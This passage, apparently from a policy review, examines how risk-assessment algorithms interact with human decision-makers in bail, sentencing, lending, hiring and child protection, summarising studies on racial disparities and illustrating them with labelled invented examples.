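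The statutes remain in force. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act protect workers from unfair AI hiring tools. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from federal agencies with the power to investigate.

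State law now matters more. The federal credit rule leaves state disparate impact laws unchanged, as Consumer Finance Monitor notes. California's rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues recommended. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if they don't intend it.

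The European Union's AI Act requires developers to write technical documentation for high-risk systems before any lawsuit arises. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, and systems that screen job applicants. Developers must also manage risks, examine their training data for bias and build systems that log their own operation. Some users must assess the effect on fundamental rights.

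None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments have moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The delay does not change the content of the developers' duties, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which discusses the amendments as proposed. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which matters because a developer cannot measure a racial gap without knowing or estimating people's race.

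## What happens when a judge is given the score

Outside simulations, judges can ignore a risk tool's score. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued that a tool's effects depend largely on what judges do with it.

### From a score to a decision

A court or legislature first decides what to recommend at each score. With the same points table, the recommendation for the 21-year-old shoplifter could be jail or release, depending on where they set the cut-off.

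The judge then decides how much to trust the forecast. Among defendants with the shoplifter's score, 48% had a new arrest. Suppose the judge has heard about his mother and new job and puts his risk at 20%. If she gives the two figures equal weight, her estimate becomes 34%. If she gives the tool a quarter of the weight, it becomes 27%. A judge who jails anyone above 30% would jail or release him depending on how much she trusts the tool.

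A recommendation can also change her decision without changing her estimate. If she releases a man who then hurts someone, voters and reporters may blame her, but she can defend herself by pointing to an official recommendation to release him. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, models this political cover. The judge in the model requires money bail, a payment the defendant must make before going home, when

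risk of misconduct × cost to her of a bad release > chance that he stays in jail × cost to her of jailing him

Suppose a judge expects 10 units of criticism for a bad release and considers jailing someone as bad as 4 units, and half of defendants can't pay. She then requires money whenever the risk is above 20%. If a lenient recommendation reduces the criticism for a bad release to 6 units, she requires money only when the risk is above 33%. She now releases a defendant with a 25% risk without requiring money, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

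The pressure can also work against defendants. McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) treats a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have a reason not to depart from, so a judge may hesitate to release someone whom the tool rates as high risk.

A judge overrides the tool when she departs from its recommendation. Overrides can produce a racial gap even if the tool's recommendations have none, as in this invented case with 100 defendants of each race.

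| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 80 | 80 |
| Judge jails them anyway | 8 | 16 |
| Tool recommends jail | 20 | 20 |
| Judge releases them anyway | 10 | 8 |
| Released in the end | 82 | 72 |

Overrides could also narrow a gap, if judges corrected a tool that was too harsh on black defendants.

### Kentucky's lenient recommendation

Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could hear a defendant's risk level but received no advice about what to do with it. A court officer used 12 yes-or-no questions to score the defendant from 0 to 24 points, then phoned the judge and reported only whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high. The judge decided within minutes, without seeing the defendant.

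A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature had set a far more lenient standard than the one judges were using. About 90% of defendants qualified for a recommendation of release without money bail, but judges had been releasing only 32% that way. To match existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4, instead of all scores below 14.

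Albright analysed more than 130,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so they served as a comparison group. Their treatment hardly changed, while the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose 15 percentage points from 31%.

Among defendants near the 14-point line, Albright estimated an increase of 7.6 percentage points from a base of 16%, or almost half. The 2025 revision lowers this to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, or 30–40%. Judges seem to have consulted the risk level in only about 80% of cases before the law required it, so part of the change may have come from judges hearing the forecast for the first time. The lower end of the range allows for this.

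The best evidence that the recommendation itself affected judges' decisions comes from people accused of misdemeanors who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges could see without the tool that these people were low risk, yet the share released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright attributes this to the political cover that the recommendation gave judges. Judges may also have felt obliged to do what the legislature asked, and the data cannot separate the two motives.

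Albright cites a similar result at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. David Hausman found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

#### A wider racial gap at equal scores

In the 2024 version of the paper, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for black defendants. The difference also appeared between black and white defendants with identical scores, whom judges had treated about equally before the law took effect. Overall, black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, a gap of 3.3 points would have remained because more black defendants were rated high risk.

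Most of this seems to have come from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge in her analysis, the racial difference in that effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The judges who responded most to the law tended to work in places where few defendants were black. According to Albright, Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) had found the same pattern.

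Suppose that before the law takes effect, the judges in two counties each release 30% of white defendants and 30% of black defendants without money bail. One county has 900 white and 100 black defendants, and its judge then raises the rate to 50% for both groups. The other county has 300 of each, and its judge raises the rate to only 35% for both. Across the two counties, the rate is now 46% for white defendants and 39% for black defendants, though neither judge treats the races differently.

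In the Kentucky data, judges whose caseloads had a 10-point larger share of black defendants responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places expect less political cover for leniency. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county is rural, so it may partly reflect differences between urban and rural courts. The 2025 revision also leaves race out of its main findings.

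The Kentucky result resembles disparate impact more than disparate treatment. A single statewide recommendation put black defendants at a greater disadvantage because the judges who heard most of their cases were the least willing to follow it. Better predictions would not close the gap, because it arose among people with the same score.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003, Virginia introduced a tool to identify people convicted of felonies who could safely receive an alternative to prison, such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but often departed from its recommendations. The tool produced no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

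An earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, which may explain why the total hardly changed. A tool meant to spare low-risk offenders can also make judges harsher towards everyone else.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences than the tool's advice would imply, whereas black defendants received longer ones. The effect of race could reflect bias. Age is harder to interpret, because a sentencing judge may properly consider more than risk. Young people reoffend more, so risk tools give them higher scores, but many judges think the young are less to blame. A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old may agree with the forecast and still think prison would be unjust.

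Stevenson and Doleac also simulated sentencing in which judges always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people whom judges imprisoned would have behaved like released people with the same score. If judges had noticed real signs of danger that the score did not reflect, the simulation would understate reoffending.

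Judges also relied on the tool less over time. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that its use varied greatly among Virginia's judges, and a survey showed that judges were divided about whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

In a later study of Virginia, Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues looked more closely at the recommendations, examining more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). Low-risk offenders' chances of staying out of jail rose by 16% in drug cases, 11% in fraud cases and 6% in larceny cases. This need not contradict Stevenson and Doleac, who measured the tool's effect on sentencing as a whole and found longer sentences for high-risk offenders.

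Judges also became more even-handed between men and women, but not between races. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, they rejected the recommendation more often for black offenders than for similar white offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive probation, and their jail terms were about a month longer on average. The comparison accounts only for recorded facts, so judges may have had other reasons for some of these decisions. Still, the result agrees with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges departed from the tool in ways that hurt black defendants.

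Ho also argues that following the tool reduces reoffending. Tulane University reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative to incarceration, compared with 26% when the judge chose incarceration. But judges may have recognised that some people were more dangerous than their scores suggested and jailed them for that reason. In that case, some of the difference would have existed whatever the sentence.

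### Experiments with identical information

Court records don't include everything a judge knew, so researchers have also tested how people use scores when everyone receives the same facts. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw an algorithm's advice. They changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen compared participants who saw an algorithm's prediction with others who did not. Those who saw it predicted more accurately and made fewer false positive errors about both black and white defendants, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. The algorithm's advice also affected predictions about high-risk black and white defendants unequally.

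The participants were members of the public, whereas Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested judges in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020). The judges read about a case, with or without a risk assessment, in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively well off. The assessment made them less likely to jail the better-off defendant but more likely to jail the poor one. Judges may ordinarily see hardship as a reason for leniency, but treat it as a warning sign when a report draws their attention to risk.

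Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, hidden differences between defendants cannot explain this result. But a judge's sentence in an experiment has no consequences, so the effect may be larger or smaller in court.

### Which overrides improve on the tool

An override is useful if the judge knows something important that the tool leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies how often this happens in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges had used risk scores for years. The data cover 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

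The city's tool was a points table much like the PSA, with separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest. It recommended detention only for the roughly 16% of defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The tool still affected their decisions. At the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention, the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points.

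A judge who overrides the tool may simply want to release more people than its designers did, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 11 of the 80 defendants the tool rates safest would do so, her choices raise the misconduct rate by 2.5 points, from 13.75% to 16.25%. The researchers estimated the tool's rate by extending the trend across strict and lenient judges, as Arnold and colleagues had done in New York.

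On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, so judges' concentration on the worst crimes doesn't seem to explain it.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% if the city released everyone and 13.8% if it released only those whom the tool recommended releasing, so following the tool was less than one point better than choosing at random. The judges' poor results account for most of the difference between them and the tool.

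The share of judges who beat the tool is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 6 points, and could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. But the differences among judges are probably not just luck, because a judge's performance in the earlier half of her cases predicted her performance in the later half fairly well.

About a third of judges produced a smaller unwarranted disparity between white and non-white defendants than the tool would have, so for most judges the tool alone would have been at least as fair. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to produce a smaller disparity, though they did not eliminate it. In New York, however, Arnold and colleagues found that boosted trees would have produced a much larger disparity than judges did, so a comparison between people and algorithms in one city may not hold in another.

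#### What the better judges do differently

To look for reasons, the researchers divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. A judge counted as high-skill unless she had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, so some of the "high-skill" judges may not have beaten it.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, and they used the facts in its formula in much the same way. Years of experience, race, sex, party and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict skill, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

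High-skill and low-skill judges differed mainly in how they used facts outside the formula. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the tool's inputs. High-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so whatever made them depart from their usual practice helped. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, as the New York judges did in the earlier simulation. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the judge's extra information (U) outweighed the noise (ε) only for the high-skill group.

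Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people whose pre-hearing reports showed no phone number or an address in another state, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. They also required money bail about 10 percentage points more often. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with a victim.

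Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking events. After a low-skill judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 points. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from one man's crime, so this looks like the exaggerated stereotyping that Arnold and colleagues suspected in Miami.

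In a survey, low-skill judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail. High-skill judges said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay. These are only correlations, and nobody has shown that teaching a judge to ask about mental health would improve her decisions. But they suggest that a court should be cautious about banning overrides, since a ban would also remove the few that add useful information. The court could instead track which judges' overrides turn out well.

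The study can't show whether giving judges the score improved their decisions, because every judge in the city had it. A judge who did worse than the tool might have done even worse without the score.

### The Wisconsin trial

To answer that question, researchers ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a PSA report in randomly chosen cases and not in the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the first field trial of its kind. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) and Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) report its results, which cover 1,891 cases.

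When judges had the report, they followed its recommendation in about 70% of cases. They would often have made the same decision without it, so the 70% doesn't measure the report's influence. More importantly, having the report made no significant difference to how often judges were too harsh on people who would not reoffend, or too lenient with people who would. The same was true for men and women and across racial groups.

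The trial found no racial difference, but it could easily have missed one as large as the 8 points in Kentucky. If researchers split 1,891 cases evenly and measure an outcome that occurs in 30% of them, a rough calculation suggests that an overall effect would have to be about 4 points or more to be statistically significant. If a quarter of the defendants were black, the effect would have to differ between races by nearly 10 points.

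Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of judges who did not have the report. Judges in the trial could release a defendant on a signature or require a small or large cash payment. The tool recommended unnecessary cash payments more often than those judges required them, and it made more errors overall.

This is compatible with the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than a similar tool. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the tool ranked defendants. The Wisconsin comparison also depends on the tool's cut-offs. A points table could rank people well and still produce harsh recommendations because officials set the cut-offs too low. A county with that problem could raise them without changing the formula.

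One trial in one county is weak evidence about courts with different judges, cut-offs or political pressures. Its design may also make the tool's effect look smaller than it is, because a judge who sees the report in half of her cases could apply what she learns from it to the rest. In Kentucky, a recommendation backed by the legislature changed decisions a great deal, even though the forecast was not new. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who do not discuss the Kentucky studies, conclude that risk tools have had at most very modest effects. Their conclusion seems right about accuracy but too strong about who goes to jail.

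### Reviews of the wider evidence

The trial's null result differs from the average result of earlier, weaker studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review in which Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of courts and other agencies that adopted a tool. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. If 40% of people would otherwise go to jail, a 37% reduction in the odds would lower that share to about 30%.

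But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak overall. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people. In a study that compares jail rates before and after such a reform, what looks like an effect of the tool may come from new laws or judges' changing attitudes.

In a 2024 review of 21 articles, Spencer Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that the tools had widened racial disparities, though they too complained that few of the studies were good. If overrides widen the gap in some counties and narrow it in others, a review could also find no overall change even though the tool greatly affected defendants in both.

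## Lending, hiring and child protection

Judges make the final bail decisions in American courts, but some lenders let software approve loans without anyone meeting the borrower. Researchers can therefore compare real lending decisions made with and without face-to-face contact, which they can't do for bail.

### Mortgage prices with and without a loan officer

A loan officer in a branch sees the applicant's face, hears an accent and can negotiate the interest rate, while an online lender works from a form, a credit report and an address. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared how much more each kind of lender charged black and Latino borrowers than other borrowers of equal risk.

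It is usually hard to show that two borrowers pose equal risk, because a lender knows things about them that researchers don't. Researchers can avoid this problem in the American mortgage market, where lenders pass many of their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take on the risk of default for a fee. The fee depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the price of the house. If two borrowers match on both, the lender pays the same fee for each and has no risk-based reason to charge one of them more.

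Lenders charged minority borrowers more. In a 2019 version of the paper, Bartlett and colleagues put the gap at 7.9 hundredths of a percentage point on loans to buy a home and 3.6 hundredths on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, the larger gap costs about $158 a year. The 2022 version, which also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), puts the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year. The gaps were widest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

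The two versions differ on online lenders. The 2019 paper found less price discrimination by algorithms and suggested that removing face-to-face contact can help. In the 2022 version, online lenders' price gaps were about the same as other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and were smaller only on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

Software that sets loan prices without a face-to-face meeting can still charge minority borrowers more if it raises prices for people who are unlikely to compare offers. If such people are more common in minority neighbourhoods, the software can use addresses to identify them. It then predicts how high a price a borrower will accept, not whether he will repay. Bartlett and colleagues note that this kind of pricing is legal in itself, but not if it results in discrimination.

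Their 2019 findings on approvals favour the online lenders more clearly. They estimated that lenders rejected between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015, but found no discrimination in online lenders' approvals. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices, because approval depends on more than the two facts that set the fee.

### Pandemic loans that carried no risk

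The Paycheck Protection Program gave American businesses about $806 billion in loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications and decided which firms to serve, but they had almost no reason to predict who would repay because the federal government guaranteed the loans. At conventional banks, applications were handled by employees who might know or guess the owner's race, while automated lenders used software to process the documents.

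Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) that black-owned firms got Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021) found that these firms were least likely to get the loans from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement had the most influence.

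The pattern alone doesn't prove that banks discriminated, because black owners might have preferred to apply online. Two further results make discrimination a more likely explanation. When conventional banks automated their own processing, their lending to black-owned firms rose. On an online marketplace that passed applications to lenders more or less at random, black applicants were less likely to get any loan if a conventional lender received their application. Howell and colleagues also found that differences in application behaviour, existing bank relationships, firm performance and fraud could not fully explain the gap.

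Automation helped in three ways: it took the decision away from people who might discriminate, let lenders reach places without a branch, and made small loans worth processing. Only the first involves prejudice. If a lender earns a 5% fee, a $15,000 loan brings in $750, which is a loss if an employee's time costs $1,000 and a profit if software does the work for $100. If black-owned firms tended to ask for smaller amounts, a bank that turned away all small loans would have hurt them more than other firms, even if its staff had no bias.

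The study is strong evidence that removing human discretion can reduce a racial gap, but we can learn little from it about risk scores because the software didn't have to assess risk.

### A sharper model of default

Most lenders have to predict default. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, trained traditional and machine-learning models on American mortgage records and compared their predictions for the same borrowers. They did not compare either kind of model with loan officers. Machine learning predicted default better, but black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to it.

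A flexible model can have this effect without using race or any proxy for it. In the following invented case, two groups of equal size both have debt payments averaging 30% of income, but the payments vary more in group B. The older model can only fit a straight line to the data, while the flexible model learns the true rates.

| Debt payments | Share of group A | Share of group B | Default rate predicted by the straight line | Default rate predicted by the flexible model |
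|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of income | 10% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| 30% of income | 80% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 40% of income | 10% | 40% | 8% | 9% |

The straight-line model gives both groups an average risk of 5%. The flexible model lowers the average to 4.4% in group A and raises it to 5.6% in group B. Predicted risk falls for four-fifths of group A and rises for four-fifths of group B. Every new prediction is correct, so most of group B had been paying too little for their risk under the straight-line model.

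Machine learning could also widen the gap by finding proxies for race, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. But they attribute most of the increase in the interest-rate gap to flexibility, so deleting proxies for race would do little to close it.

Removing loan officers and using a more accurate model can thus have opposite effects on the gap in interest rates between groups. Suppose a lender adds 0.2 points of interest for each point of predicted default, and its loan officers add another 0.08 points for members of group B. With the straight-line model, group B pays 0.08 points more on average, entirely because of unequal treatment of equal risks. If the lender dismisses its loan officers and adopts the flexible model, the unequal treatment disappears, but group B pays 0.24 points more on average because the flexible model predicts a higher risk of default for the group.

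Whether the second lender discriminates less depends on the definition of discrimination. It treats people with the same debts alike, so a disparate treatment complaint would fail, but a disparate impact complaint would be stronger than before. According to a summary of the same research, Fuster and colleagues expected better predictions to increase approvals in every group, even though average prices could rise for black and Hispanic borrowers.

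These results come from simulations on loans already granted, so they leave out rejected applicants. Missed payments are a fairly trustworthy outcome measure because banks record them whoever the borrower is. But overcharged borrowers are a little more likely to fall behind, so past discrimination could still affect the record.

### Hiring algorithms that try unfamiliar candidates

Employers usually have worse data than banks. A firm learns how well applicants do only if it interviews or hires them, and its managers often decide what counts as doing well.

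*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) examines applications for professional services jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés. About 10% of those it interviewed received an offer, according to MIT Sloan. A human screener can see the applicant's name on a résumé. The paper's algorithms used application data to predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed.

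The researchers compared the company's own choices with those of three algorithms. One learned from past interviews and then stayed fixed. Another worked the same way but kept learning from the candidates it selected. The last also kept learning, and it added a bonus to a candidate's score when it was unsure how good that kind of candidate was:

score = predicted chance of a hire + bonus for uncertainty

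Suppose the company has interviewed 400 applicants from familiar backgrounds and hired 48, or 12%. It has interviewed only 20 from an unfamiliar background and hired 2, or 10%. An algorithm that ranks people by past success will keep choosing the familiar applicants. The company will never find out whether the 10% was bad luck, because it will interview nobody else from the smaller group.

If the bonus equals one standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted each estimate, it adds 1.6 points to the familiar group's score and 6.7 points to the unfamiliar group's. The scores become 13.6% and 16.7%, so the algorithm interviews more applicants from the unfamiliar group. The bonus shrinks as results come in. If 10 of the first 100 applicants from the unfamiliar group succeed, its bonus falls to 3 points and its score to 13%, so the algorithm returns to the familiar group. If 15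 succeed, the algorithm keeps choosing the unfamiliar group.

In the company's data, the algorithm with the bonus selected a more diverse group of candidates than the company had chosen, and those candidates were more likely to be hired. The two algorithms without the bonus also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer black and Hispanic applicants. All three learned from the same company's past, so the difference came from whether the algorithm looked for evidence missing from its training data.

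This result is limited because the researchers had to estimate how applicants whom the company never interviewed would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. The study also counts candidates as "good" if the company's own interviewers chose to hire them. If those interviewers underrate black candidates, the algorithm will learn that interviewing black candidates seldom leads to a hire. A bonus for an unusual degree or career is easy to defend legally, but a court might see disparate treatment if race itself helps to determine the bonus.

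Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* tested a résumé-screening algorithm in a field experiment on white-collar hiring. The candidates the algorithm selected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer, 18% more likely to accept it, and more productive once hired. The gains came largely from people with unconventional applications, such as those without an elite degree, a referral or prior experience.

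Cowgill's explanation is that inconsistent human screening produces good training data. If screeners reject every applicant from an ordinary college, an algorithm can't learn that some of them would have been excellent. But if screeners inconsistently let a few through, and those few do well, the algorithm can learn that the usual rejections were mistakes. Li and colleagues' bonus deliberately creates the same opportunity to learn. The experiment's gains for unconventional candidates don't establish that any racial group benefited.

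Trials of automated assessment have so far produced more evidence about sex than about race. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Women were more likely to finish an application when they expected AI to assess it, which narrowed the gap in completion between women and men. Human evaluators rated women lower than men, but the difference disappeared when the evaluators saw the AI's scores. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an automated voice interviewer built on a language model, or a choice between them. Applicants interviewed by the software reported sex discrimination about half as often as those interviewed by humans. These reports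 reflect how applicants felt they had been treated, and human recruiters still made the final decisions.

### The Allegheny screening tool

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a child protection agency has to decide quickly whether to investigate. A needless investigation is intrusive and frightening for the family, but a missed case can leave a child with an abuser.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child protection call screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it works. The screener reads the allegation and the family's records, and can often learn the child's race from the caller or the county's database. The tool uses records from child protection, courts, jails and other county services, but not race.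 It predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates, and turns the prediction into a score from 1 to 20.

For most families, the screener sees the score and decides whether to investigate. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves a decision not to. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the tool affects only other reports, mostly of neglect.

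The algorithm predicts whether a child will be removed, an outcome open to label bias because people decide it. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study in which calls about black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Pennsylvania's courts and caseworkers act similarly, an accurate forecast of removal will overstate the danger to black children.

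#### Two findings that seem to conflict

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of black and white children investigated, while the workers who used it produced a gap of 9 points. After the county sent the researchers updated data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the main result held. The Pulitzer Center reports a similar estimate from another study, which found that the tool alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of black children and about half of all others.

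Workers narrowed the gap by looking at the whole case and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who thought a prison term from ten years ago was no longer relevant.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared the years before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, screeners investigated reports about black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among families with the same score and similar reports, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1. The estimated unwarranted disparity, which is the gap between black and white children with the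 same potential for future maltreatment, fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points.

Both findings can be true because they use different comparisons. The tool alone would produce a wider gap than the workers, but the workers produce a narrower gap with the tool than they did without it. For example, in an invented case with 100 reports about black children and 100 about white children, 40 of the black children and 30 of the white children have high scores.

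| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone: 60% of high-scoring black children, 50% of high-scoring white children, 40% of everyone else | 48 | 43 | 5 |
| Workers with a default that raises both high-scoring rates to 70% | 52 | 49 | 3 |
| Tool alone: everyone with a high score and nobody else | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The default helps because workers had been treating children with the same high score differently. Using the tool alone means children with equal scores are treated the same, but it produces the widest overall gap because more black children have high scores. People who worry about unequal treatment of similar families would find the tool fairest, while those who distrust the scores would prefer to keep workers involved in the decisions.

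The real data fit this explanation. Among families with scores of 18 to 20, the racial gap was 9.2 points before the tool and fell by 6.0 points. The tool mainly increased investigations in this group, and the results suggest it added high-risk white children whom screeners had missed. So the gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more white families, which is a gain only if those investigations did some good.

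Rittenhouse and colleagues found some evidence that they did. The share of reports that screeners dismissed but that led to a child's removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for black children. The share that led to an investigation without any confirmed allegation also fell, from 21.7% to 17.8% for white children and from 24.8% to 20.2% for black children. But these measures rely on the agency's own judgements about which allegations were true and which children to remove.

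Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Other changes in the county could also have affected the comparison over time, although screeners' treatment of the two groups had shown no consistent trend before 2016. The overall gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then widened again, while the improvement among cases with the highest scores lasted. This suggests that the default, rather than the score, caused the lasting change.

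### Randomised trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which avoided the problem of comparing different years. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. The score summarised the family's history but did not account for the new allegation, and it came with no default decision.

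The researchers measured outcomes using hospital records, which the agency does not control. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Admissions for injuries were 21% lower, but that estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. These teams did not investigate more families overall.

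The evidence about race is much weaker, because only 170 of the children were black. Among children with below-average risk, teams without the score investigated black children 60 percentage points more often than other children. Teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. The smallest group in this comparison had only 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimates also suggest that the tool at least halved the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error and withdrew.

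Their simulations suggest that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have. Workers appear to have protected Hispanic and low-income children from the extra investigations that a score-based rule would have caused, while the score limited workers' scrutiny of low-risk black children.

A larger trial at a later stage of the process also produced reassuring results on race. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score in a trial covering 4,752 children's cases. Supervisors given the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and fewer new reports of maltreatment followed. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

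#### What caseworkers say about the scores

The Colorado teams investigated families with high and low scores about equally often, whether or not they could see the scores. Their notes suggest that seeing the score led them to consider other things, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report.

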